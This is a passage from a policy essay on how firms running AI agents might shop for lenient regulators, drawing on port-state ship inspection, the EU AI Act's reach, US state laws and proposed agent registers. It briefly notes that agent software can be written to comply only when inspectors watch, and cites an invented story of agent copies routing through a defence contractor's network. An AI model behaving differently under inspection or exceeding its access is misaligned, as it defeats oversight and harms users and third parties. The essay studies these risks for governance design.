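| Tunisia | 31 | 5 | 16.1% | 0 | 5 | Grey |

Tunisia has a higher detention rate than Palau but a better grade, because its five detentions in 31 inspections could just about be bad luck, whereas Palau's 60 in 517 could not.

The 7% yardstick is generous. Paris MoU describes a flag below the white limit as significantly better than average, but the average detention rate is only about 4%, and Panama's is clearly above that. If the members lowered *p* to 4%, the black limit for Panama would fall to 254, and one of the world's largest registers would move from the white list to the black list. The members may be reluctant to face the consequences of that change, but they plan to introduce a new method in July 2027.

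Owners benefit from a white-listed flag because only ships that fly one can qualify as low-risk and go 36 months without a routine inspection. Registers can therefore attract owners of good ships by turning away bad ships. In 2025 Panama announced that it would stop admitting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old.

### What inspection changed

In 2025 the inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections, found faults in 9,879 of them and detained the ship in 4.18% of all inspections. They imposed 19 bans, up from 15 the year before. The detention rate was lower in 2019, at 2.99%, but about 3.9% in 2016 and 2017, so it is hard to see a long-term trend. The rate is also a poor guide to the average ship, because inspectors look for risky ones.

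The evidence is better on how an inspection affects an individual ship. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and reported in 2008 that ships had 63% fewer faults at the next inspection. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, since a ship with an unusually bad result tends to do better the next time. But owners also have a reason to repair faults that could keep their ships in port.

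The effect on the choice of flag is harder to measure. Open registers had roughly 30% of world tonnage in 1980, two years before the Paris agreement, and the ten largest now have 55%, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Inspection may instead have influenced shipowners' choice among open registers. The five largest each have at most one bad mark on 19 criteria in the industry's own ratings, as reported in MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The ten flags on the Paris black list together had at most about 3% of world capacity at the start of 2025, based on UNCTAD's figures.

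In *Flagging Standards* (2006), Elizabeth DeSombre found that pressure from ports and others had led many open registers to raise their standards, though usually not to the level of the strictest countries. She called the result a race to the middle. The large registers also have newer ships, which would do better under any flag, so port inspection can't account for all of the improvement.

If this is roughly right, port inspection reduced the harm from regime shopping without reducing regime shopping. Owners still save on taxes and wages, which inspectors mostly leave alone, but they save less by running a dangerous ship. Inspectors also don't need to tell regime shoppers from harmless firms, which B had to do in the earlier example, because the costs fall on dangerous ships whatever the owner's motives.

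### False flags and missed ports

All this depends on inspectors being able to identify each ship. A ship can change its name and flag in a few days, but it keeps the same IMO number until it is scrapped. The treaty on safety at sea makes this number mandatory, and the companies that own and run ships must have permanent numbers too. When an inspector enters a ship's number, the database shows its past faults, detentions and bans, even if the ship has since changed its name.

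The number is only as reliable as the documents used to obtain it. IMO describes fraudsters who submit false documents to obtain ship numbers, set up convincing websites for fake registers, or broadcast the identity of a different ship. Other ships keep flying a flag after their registration ends. The agency first considered the problem in 2017, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported that about 73 ships were using its flag without permission.

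The problem has since grown. The agency counted 529 falsely flagged ships in the year to April 2026, and nearly 40 countries found that others were misusing their flags, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026). Many of the ships carry oil in defiance of sanctions. The maritime data company Windward found 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags at the end of March 2026 and linked 88% of them to Western sanctions (Riviera, 2026).

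Sanctions explain much of this. An owner who fails a port inspection can repair the ship and go back to ordinary business, but the owner of a sanctioned tanker usually can't, and respectable registers don't want the ship. UNCTAD reports that the average time between a ship coming under sanctions and changing its flag halved in 2025. Once such an owner runs out of real flags, using a false one makes the owner's position little worse. The sanctions may still be worth it, but they have pushed some of the oldest and worst-insured tankers beyond the reach of any flag state.

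In April 2026, IMO's legal committee approved guidelines on registering ships. Under the guidelines, according to the *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's register, a register should verify who really owns a ship, check its number, history and insurance, and make sure that it has left its previous register. The last check works like an exit condition, though the new register applies it. The guidelines are voluntary, and the committee did not fully agree on how registers should treat national sanctions, but The Maritime Executive calls the guidelines a major reform. They will help an honest register with a small staff, but a website that sells Malawian registrations without Malawi's knowledge will presumably ignore them.

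A flag state may also try to get rid of a ship in trouble. LISCR reports 409 new cases in 2025 of owners abandoning their crews, often without the insurance that should pay for their wages and journey home. Some registers removed ships while such cases were still open. The committee's discussion made clear that removing a ship does not end the duties the flag state already had. The same could happen with AI firms. E might welcome the firm with the purchasing agent, then strike it off the company register a week after the restaurants complain.

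Owners can also avoid inspection without false papers by staying away from the ports that inspect ships. The Paris rules cover ships that call at a port or anchorage to do business there. A tanker can load at a Baltic port in Russia, which no longer takes part in the Paris MoU, then pass Denmark and France and deliver its oil in Asia without stopping in a member country. Coastal countries generally have to let foreign ships pass. The Paris MoU acknowledges that ships that only pass through fall outside its regular system, although an accident could still spill their oil on a member's coast.

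Sailing under a false flag is a serious risk, since a ship with no valid registration has no country to protect it. In September 2025 French forces boarded the tanker Boracay off the Atlantic coast because they doubted its claim to Benin's flag. But boarding a tanker at sea requires a navy and a willingness to risk a diplomatic dispute, so it is much harder than detaining one in port, which an inspector can do by filling out a form.

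### What could serve as a port for AI agents?

Unlike a ship, the purchasing agent run by the firm in B doesn't have to be registered anywhere, so no country is automatically responsible for it. D also can't detain the agent as it could a ship. If D shuts out one copy, the firm can start another under a different name within minutes. A ban would therefore have to cover the firm, and perhaps the people who control it, as well as the software.

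D needs some point that the agent can't easily avoid and where somebody can refuse it access. Cloud hosts are one candidate, because the agent has to run on somebody's computers and a few American companies rent out most of the world's cloud capacity. The host can switch the agent off, which most regulators can't do. But the host normally doesn't know what the agent is doing, and customers would object if it started looking. A small firm can also move to one of hundreds of other hosts, or buy a computer.

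App stores look more like ports in one respect, because Apple and Google already review software before they admit it and can remove it later. An app store would be a good place to inspect a personal shopping agent on people's phones. Inspection there would miss the firm in B, whose restaurants can use a website instead.

For this agent, payment systems are probably the best choice. The agent can't do its job without paying suppliers, and the suppliers in D want money in their bank accounts. Card networks already refuse access in something like this way. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants whose accounts banks have closed for reasons such as fraud, and banks have to check it before they take on a new merchant. A similar list could cover firms whose agents have caused serious harm. But a payment company can see that the agent spent $10,000 and can't see that the oil was bad, so it would need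 the results of someone else's inspection. Agents could also avoid the check by paying in crypto tokens, if the suppliers accepted them.

None of these would catch every agent. The agent that writes false election stories in Nussbaum's example has nothing to buy and would have to get past social networks instead. An agent that breaks into computers in D from a server abroad is more like the tanker that sails past, because it does damage without asking anyone in D for anything.

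Port inspectors are public officials, and shipowners can appeal against their decisions. A marketplace or cloud host that inspects a firm's agent may sell a competing one, and would then have a commercial reason to find faults. It would be safer for D to set the standard, let these companies check agents against it at the point of access, and let firms appeal to someone independent.

Agents would need to be inspected differently from ships. A ship that leaves Rotterdam with working fire doors will probably still have them in Piraeus, but a firm can change its agent's instructions or underlying model an hour after passing a test. Software can also be written to comply only when officials are watching, as Uber's Greyball was. Inspections every six or 12 months would therefore reveal little. It would make more sense to inspect after every major change and check samples of the agent's real orders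 in between.

Grading regimes by their agents' results would also be difficult. The Paris formula assumes that each inspection adds new evidence about a flag. If D tests 300 agents from E and all of them fail because they use the same faulty model, D has learned a lot about one developer but very little about E's regulator. If D tests only 30 separate agents, E could have five failures, or 17%, before going on the black list.

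The largest difference is that port inspectors enforce detailed treaties that most flag states have accepted. An inspector can detain a ship registered in Panama over its fire doors because Panama agreed to the same rule. No treaty specifies in similar detail what a purchasing agent must do, so D would have to write its own standard and apply it to firms whose governments never agreed to it.

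## Rules set by the market an agent serves

Country D has no detailed treaty to enforce, but it can still write rules for its own market. If it applies them to every agent that buys for restaurants in D, the firm has the same duties whether it runs its agent from B, E or D itself. Like port inspection, this effects-based rule applies whatever the firm's motives. The firm can still move, but the rule removes much of the reward for doing so.

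### When moving still pays

Suppose that D requires a person to approve every large order. In this example, which uses invented figures, the approvals cost the firm $200,000 a year and the fine for skipping them is $1 million. If the firm skips them while it has an office in D, there is a 40% chance each year that D catches it and collects the fine. Skipping the approvals would cost $400,000 a year on average, so the firm pays for the approvals. If the rule covered only firms based in D, the firm could move to E and save the $200,000.

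Under an effects-based rule the duty follows the firm to E, but D's power to collect may not. If the chance of collecting falls to 5%, ignoring the rule costs only $50,000 on average, and moving still pays. D could raise the fine above $4 million, but a small firm couldn't pay that. D would do better to threaten the firm's business with the restaurants, which brings in $480,000 a year in commission. A 40% chance of losing that is worth $192,000, which together with the fine is enough to make the firm comply. In general, a firm abroad complies if

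*pF* + *qR* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that D collects the fine *F*, *q* is the chance that D shuts the firm out, *R* is what the firm earns in D each year, and *c* is the yearly cost of complying. A large company with many customers in D has a lot to lose. A firm that plans to make a few quick sales and disappear has almost nothing to lose, and an effects-based rule will do little about it.

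### Article 2 and Recital 22

The EU's AI Act is the best-known AI law of this kind. *Article 2*, as amended in 2026, sets out its scope (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act covers providers (roughly, developers) that put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (point a), and deployers in the EU (point b). It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (point c).

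The European Commission's *Recital 22*, part of the Act's preamble, gives the aim of point (c) as preventing "the circumvention of this Regulation". Without it, a company in the EU could avoid the rules by sending data to a firm abroad and getting back the results of a high-risk system that nobody had sold or used in the EU.

The recital covers output that is "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article covers output that "is used" there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) calls this difference material. Suppose the firm in B serves only restaurants outside the EU, and one of them forwards the agent's list of suppliers to a sister restaurant in Lyon. The article seems to cover the firm, although the recital doesn't. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, so the firm would be unwise to rely on the recital. But read literally, the article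 would cover any company whose AI-written email somebody forwards to Paris, so a court will probably look for some sign that the company expected its output to be used in the EU.

Suppose that D is the only country in the example that is in the EU. The firm in B is a deployer under point (c), because its agent's orders take effect in D. Point (c) also covers the company in A that built the agent, as does point (a) if the company sells the agent in the EU. Moving to E or D doesn't take the firm outside the Act. Point (c) still applies if the firm moves its servers, staff or legal seat to E, and point (b) applies instead if it moves to D.

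### Which duties are in force

However, falling under the Act may mean very little in practice, because in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's most demanding rules through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Duties | Apply from | Effect on the purchasing agent |
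|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | None, if it only buys supplies |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Fall on the company that built the underlying model |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Matters when the agent writes to a supplier's sales staff |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit | December 2027 | Probably none |
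| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2028 | None |

Buying cooking oil is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties that might have helped the restaurant, such as risk management and human oversight, would probably not apply to this agent even after December 2027. They probably would apply if the agent also chose which kitchen staff to hire. As things stand, the firm would gain almost nothing by escaping the Act, and the restaurant has to rely on its contract and ordinary sales law.

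The delay also rewards developers that enter the market early. According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully sold a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. That may suit a machine that stays the same for ten years, but it would give the developer of an agent a reason to avoid improving it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models by evaluating the models, restricting access to them and fining the companies that build them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU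 AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, but they have enough European customers to want to answer.

### A representative in the EU

Regulators find it easier to deal with a foreign company if it has a local representative who must respond to them. The European Commission's *Article 22* requires non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU before they offer a high-risk system there. Article 54, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, does the same for general-purpose models, except for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The representative must keep the technical documents for ten years and hand them over on request. For high-risk systems, it must also provide any logs that the provider controls.

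The representative must resign and tell the authorities if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act. This warns regulators, but it also removes their local contact just when they need one. Neither article covers deployers, which is a larger gap. The firm in B chooses the agent's instructions and keeps the restaurants' accounts, but it doesn't need a representative in the EU.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the August requests that the AI Office now expects model providers to have appointed representatives. He founded a company that acts as a representative, so he has an interest in providers taking this seriously, but the law does require them to appoint one.

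### California, New York and Washington

Two American states have laws for the developers of the most powerful models. California's has applied since January 2026 and covers any company, including one based outside the state, that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and covers such models if anyone develops, deploys or operates them even partly in New York. Both laws require large developers to publish their safety plans. These developers must generally report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

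If OpenAI had carried out its threat to leave California, it would therefore still have come under the state's law. A developer could argue that a state may not regulate conduct elsewhere, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. However, that case concerned a product sold in California, which is not quite the same as a safety plan for a model trained in Texas. Neither state's law would cover the firm in B, which has never trained a model.

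Congress could remove these differences by overriding state laws with federal law, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. Six months later states were passing more of them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

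In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A state might therefore still be able to regulate what a finished agent does to its restaurants.

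The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects them to want stricter rules but notes that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws since December 2025 and maintains that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but an agency can sometimes pre-empt one, though only with power that Congress has given it.

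### Avoiding a rule without moving

If a firm can't escape a rule by moving, it has more reason to look for other ways out. Yew and colleagues sort the ways of avoiding the EU's Act into three groups. A firm can argue that its activity falls outside the Act, as with the clerk in E who approves whatever the agent chooses. It can claim an exemption, such as those for scientific research and open-source software. Or it can accept that the Act applies but present its product as belonging to a category with lighter duties.

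Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, while fines for the worst violations reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A company can therefore have a strong incentive to avoid the duties without openly breaching the Act. Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state plainly that adding a human or a layer of ordinary software doesn't take a system outside the Act. They also recommend that standards tie the exemptions to their purpose and that independent assessors check how companies classify their products.

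The third group matters most for agents, because the Act sorts systems by intended use and a general-purpose agent has no single use. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI, almost 40% of which experts could not clearly classify. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material suggested that such uses were allowed.

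Even a correctly classified agent fits the Act badly. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible, but deployers have no clear duty to put every oversight measure into practice. The Act also calls for a stop button or something similar, which is of limited use once the agent has placed 300 orders. Providers must report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system. That link may be hard to prove if the bad oil resulted from a combination of the model, a supplier's outdated website and the firm's own instructions.

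### Fining a company that isn't there

The case of Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition, suggests that regulators can struggle to collect fines from a company with no local assets. Clearview collected photographs of Europeans from the internet, and privacy regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. The Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that EU privacy law applies to it, and appears to have paid none of these fines. It also had few lawful European customers to lose, so being shut out of the market was not much of a threat. The Dutch regulator then said it would investigate whether the company's directors could be personally liable, which might at least affect where they travel.

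The firm in B is in a weaker position than Clearview because it needs suppliers, banks and restaurants in D. A court in D could order a supplier to pay the firm's commission into a blocked account, but somebody has to notice the firm first. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, who deal with general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other systems. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026 only eight EU countries had notified the Commission of the single contact point that the Act required by August 2025.

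### Products that arrive late or not at all

A company can also obey an effects-based rule by not serving the market. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, customers in most of Europe had to wait, and the company said only that it was still working on access. In September 2025 Apple launched live translation through its AirPods but withheld it from EU users until that December, blaming the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms. Both companies only delayed their products. Apple was also campaigning for the repeal of those rules, so its explanation was partly a political argument.

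By contrast, Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, bars people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there from using the models. They may still use products that others build with them. A start-up in Berlin can't build an agent on Llama 4 under this licence, while a competitor in London can build one and sell it in Berlin. The competitor comes under the AI Act as soon as it sells there, since an effects-based rule is supposed to make location irrelevant. But Meta's private decision makes location matter again by giving the start-up a reason to leave the EU.

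Whether withholding a product is a failure depends on the product. Restaurants in D are better off without an agent that would have bought spoiled food, but they lose a useful service if the agent was safe and its developer merely disliked the paperwork. Regulators rarely learn which kind of agent was withheld, because nobody in D ever uses it.

### Accepting another country's checks

Recognition can lower the cost of serving several markets, since an agent that B has tested needs no second test in D. Article 39 of the EU's Act similarly lets assessment bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU certify systems for the EU market. California's law lets state officials accept incident reports made under federal rules that are at least as strict.

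Recognition works well only between regimes of similar strength. Suppose B's inspectors catch 90 of every 100 faulty agents and E's catch 60. If D recognises only B's checks, ten faulty agents get through. If D also recognises E's, developers with faults to hide will go to E, and up to 40 will get through. D's restaurants then have only the protection of the weakest regime D recognises, so D needs some way to check how well other regimes inspect agents.

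In 2023 Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an international organisation to do this. It would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether a country's rules and enforcement met a common minimum. Members would refuse goods and services that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. If B and D had certificates and E did not, the firm could move freely between B and D but would lose the restaurants if it moved to E.

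Aviation already has a version of this. The American aviation authority judges whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States for more than two years. This gave the airlines a strong reason to want better supervision at home, which is the kind of pressure Trager and his co-authors hope for. But the downgrade also punished careful airlines for their government's failings. For AI, it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting an international body declare its supervision inadequate, and an organisation without them would cover few of the leading developers.

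Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed regulatory markets, in which a government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of harmful purchases, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must hire one of these regulators but may choose which. A private regulator with licences in B, D and E could supervise the agent in all three, so supervision would continue when the agent moved between them. The private regulators would also compete to find cheaper and better methods, which government agencies have less reason to do.

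Developers may hire whichever regulator is easiest on them. Before 2008, the companies that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark would have the government monitor results and withdraw the licences of regulators that miss their targets. This could work for cooking oil orders, because the government can count the bad ones every month. It would work much worse for disasters that happen once in twenty years, because a regulator could collect fees for years before anyone had proof that it was lax.

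### Choosing a regulator inside the EU

A common rulebook doesn't end regime shopping if companies can choose who enforces it. Under EU privacy law, a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main establishment, which is often Ireland.

OpenAI changed its position under this system while it was under investigation. Italy's regulator had opened a case about ChatGPT in 2023, when OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU and any national regulator could act. In February 2024 an Irish subsidiary became responsible for European users' data. The Italian regulator kept the part of the case about earlier conduct and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, a fine OpenAI challenged in court. The Italian regulator sent its file to the Irish regulator to deal with any ongoing violations. OpenAI had ordinary reasons to choose Dublin, where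 many American technology companies have offices. The handover resembles the sharing of files between bank supervisors, and it probably worked because EU law requires the two regulators to cooperate.

Europe's privacy regulators have since made it harder for companies to move only on paper. In a February 2024 opinion, they said a company's head office in the EU counts as its main establishment only if it decides how the company uses personal data and can have those decisions carried out. If managers in California make those decisions, the company has no lead regulator and may have to deal with every national regulator in the EU.

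The AI Act gives companies less room to choose a lenient regulator. A national authority can generally act against a risky system sold in its country, wherever in the EU the provider has its office. The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with exceptions for areas such as policing and banking. OpenAI therefore can't choose a lenient country to supervise ChatGPT under the AI Act, as it might under privacy law.

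Developers can still choose among testing schemes. The Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027, a year later than originally planned. In a sandbox, a developer tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Under the Act, participation in any sandbox is to have the same legal effect throughout the EU, so a developer could pick the least demanding one and use the results everywhere.

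Developers currently have little to gain by shopping for a lenient sandbox. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* explains that a sandbox generally can't relax the law, and that completing one doesn't create a presumption that the system complies with the Act. A participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from fines under the Act but remains liable to anyone it harms. The article warns that developers may not bother to apply. Remedies such as an EU certificate for successful participants would make shopping worse, because the most lenient sandbox would become much more valuable. The AI Office's new sandbox may help by giving national authorities a standard to match, but only if enough developers use it for those authorities to notice.

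### Whose rules, and what if they conflict?

One objection to effects-based rules is that large markets end up setting the rules for everyone, as the EU did for iPhone ports. Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence of this kind the Brussels effect. An agent built for B may come with European restrictions and a higher price to cover European paperwork, even though people in B never voted for the EU's politicians.

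But the restaurants in D never voted for B's politicians either. If D can't regulate what happens to its own restaurants, B or E will do so instead. An effects-based rule at least gives the decision to the country where the harm occurs, and the firm can avoid the rule by not serving that country.

This reply is convincing for orders but much less so for models. The firm can have a clerk approve orders for D and skip the approvals elsewhere. A developer can't cheaply train one model for the EU and another for everyone else, so EU rules about training and testing affect customers in B whether or not B wants them. D therefore has a reason to regulate what an agent does in D where it can, and to leave how developers build it to international agreement unless the danger is serious.

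The other complaint is that deployers will face conflicting duties, but often the duties differ without conflicting. If B requires approval for orders above $5,000 and D requires it above $1,000, the firm can satisfy both by using the lower limit, though this costs money and burdens a small firm more than Google.

Sometimes the firm can't obey both regimes. D might order it to keep its agent's logs for two years while B's privacy law requires it to delete them after one. A CLOUD Act warrant can create the same problem if it covers data that European law protects. As a partial solution, the Act lets a company ask an American court to modify or cancel an order that would make the company break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. D could add a similar clause to its rules for agents, excusing the firm from any duty it can't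 perform without breaking B's law.

The clause would have to exclude laws that a country passes to attract regime shoppers. Otherwise E could make it illegal to give an agent's logs to foreign regulators, and every firm in E would have an excuse. D could require the firm to show that E's law serves a purpose other than secrecy and that it has asked E's authorities for permission to hand over the logs. If they refuse, D can still make the firm store copies in D from then on, as a condition of serving D's restaurants.

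## Identity and records that follow an agent

D can shut the firm in B out of its market, and B can send E its file on the cooking oil. Neither step helps much if the firm closes, reopens in E as a new company and offers the restaurants the same agent under a new name. The renamed agent has no complaints against it because it has no recorded history. Ships keep the same identification number when their names change, but AI agents have no equivalent that everyone uses.

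### What a good name is worth

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when a marketplace can rely on reputation alone to keep the firm honest. An agent with a good reputation attracts more business. Whoever runs it can keep earning fees, or can take the money customers have entrusted to it, drop the name and start again under another.

The following example takes its percentages from the model and invents the dollar amounts. The firm charges a 6% fee and could make off with 70% of a month's orders. A well-known agent handles $1 million of orders a month, and a brand-new one handles $10,000. The firm values a dollar earned next month at 95 cents, perhaps because it has a 5% chance of losing the business anyway. To keep the sums simple, reputations change so slowly that an agent's business stays the same for as long as it keeps its name. If *V* is the agent's monthly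 orders, *f* the fee and *β* the value of next month's dollar, then honest business is worth

*fV*/(1 − *β*)

or 1.2*V* here. Stealing brings in 0.7*V* once, plus whatever the firm can make later under new names.

| Monthly orders | Stay honest | Steal, with no way back | Steal, with free new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $700,000 | $833,000 |
| $200,000 | $240,000 | $140,000 | $273,000 |
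| $10,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 | $140,000 |

If the firm cannot return under a new name, it earns more by staying honest, whatever its size. If new names are free, it can steal $7,000 from a new set of customers every month, which is worth $133,000 in total. Stealing is then the better choice for any agent with less than about $266,000 of monthly orders. A charge of $6,400 per name would stop this, because it equals the $7,000 a newcomer can steal minus the $600 it can earn in fees. But setting up a new company often costs less than $1,000.

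A less patient firm is harder to keep honest. If it values a dollar next month at 90 cents today, honest business is worth 0.6*V*, less than the 0.7*V* it can steal, so the threat of losing its name forever would not stop it. The temptation grows with its reputation, because a better-known agent can steal more. The model's formula implies that a $200,000 cost of starting again would still keep even the largest agent honest, but it assumes that a cheat always pays to come back. A real firm could keep the $700,000 and close.

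The firm can't escape a deposit by closing. Suppose the marketplace holds 20% of a month's orders and keeps the money if the firm cheats, and tying up that money costs the firm 3% a month. For the impatient firm with $1 million of orders, honesty is then worth $540,000, while stealing and closing brings in $500,000. If new names are free, though, the firm could repeat the theft on a small scale for another $45,000, and stealing would again be worth $5,000 more than honesty. So the deposit works better if new names also cost something. The drawback is that, in the model, honest agents put less effort into quality when the deposit is larger.

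A permanent name can also encourage theft. If a theft barely lowers a rating built on 50,000 orders, the firm keeps most of its reputation. In simulations by Gatta and colleagues, theft was generally profitable in more situations when the firm kept its reputation in this way than when it had to start from nothing. A register therefore helps only if customers can see the theft and give it much more weight than one bad review. The model has not been compared with data from a real market for agents.

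Customers can protect themselves by distrusting every newcomer, which makes a new name less valuable. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that a market with free pseudonyms can't do much better than this, even though honest newcomers are treated poorly at first. If the firm moves to E for cheap electricity, customers there will distrust it too unless it can prove what it did in B. Honest movers therefore have their own reason to want a record that follows them.

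### What should have a number?

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has one. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it. Chan considers identifiers most useful where a system makes payments or contacts real people. A purchasing agent does both.

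Instances can be very short-lived, however. *How to Count AIs* opens with an invented story in which a man accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI calls, because one of the agents had connected him through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision. Numbering every copy would have helped the investigators reconstruct events, but a penalty attached to a deleted copy's number would have no effect.

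The number therefore has to lead to somebody who will still be there. A later paper by Chan and others, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), calls this identity binding. Somebody checks the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or to particular actions, such as the agent's phone calls. The firm could give its purchasing service one permanent number and add a suffix for each copy of the agent. The suffix would help an engineer find the fault, and complaints would accumulate under the main number.

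Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, wants governments to run such registers. A company must already tell the state where people can serve it with legal papers, so a customer with a claim doesn't have to track down its shareholders. An agent's registration would have the same purpose. The law would also require businesses to check the registration of any agent they deal with, as employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. If a government revoked the registration, lawful businesses would stop dealing with the agent, so Hadfield calls registration a kind of "off-switch".

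The duty to check is the part that matters most for regime shopping. If suppliers in D may sell only to agents on D's register, the firm gains nothing by running its agent from E. D doesn't have to penalize the firm itself, because it can fine its own suppliers. Suppliers would need software that checks each order automatically, or the duty would be a nuisance for a small wholesaler. D would also have to register the people who control the firm. Otherwise they could form a new company and get a new number with no record of violations.

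Since 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly have proposed a separate register for the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government confidentially how they trained a model, how they tested it and what risks they know of, but they would not have to meet any standard. Here too, commercial buyers would have to check the registration, so a foreign developer would need it to sell in the country.

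These are proposals, and no country seems to have a general register of AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, still list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure. They also point out that once agents deal with strangers on the open internet, the companies that deployed them can't put many of the necessary controls in place. For example, a company can give its agent an ID number but can't make anyone else check it.

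Private designs are further along. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, defines separate registers for identities, customers' feedback and technical proofs. Each agent gets a lasting entry that records which blockchain address controls it. But Gatta and colleagues explain that the standard doesn't require anyone to verify who owns the address, and that a new address costs little. The entry would help an honest firm prove its history, but a dishonest firm could still abandon its entry and register again under a new address.

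### A company run by AI

*How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes a new legal form called the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would treat an action as the A-corp's own only if an AI presented that certificate.

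The A-corp is supposed to solve two identity problems. The article uses "thin" identity to mean knowing which human stands behind an action, and the A-corp provides this because its owners must identify themselves. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart by their goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm. The article argues that financial incentives make this possible. Agents need computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp owns that computing power. A reckless agent could cost the A-corp its assets, so the AI that holds the certificate has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and A-corps that choose badly run out of money and disappear.

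The first half of this proposal is ordinary company law with better records, and the second half is an untested prediction. Companies that waste their resources go out of business, but these are not always the ones that hurt other people. The certificate also matters only when an agent needs the law's help, for example to enforce a contract, so an agent that breaks into a computer has no reason to present it.

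In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing agents. The law has recognised non-human persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, but each acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. On this view, a government could get most of the benefit by requiring a named human for every agent.

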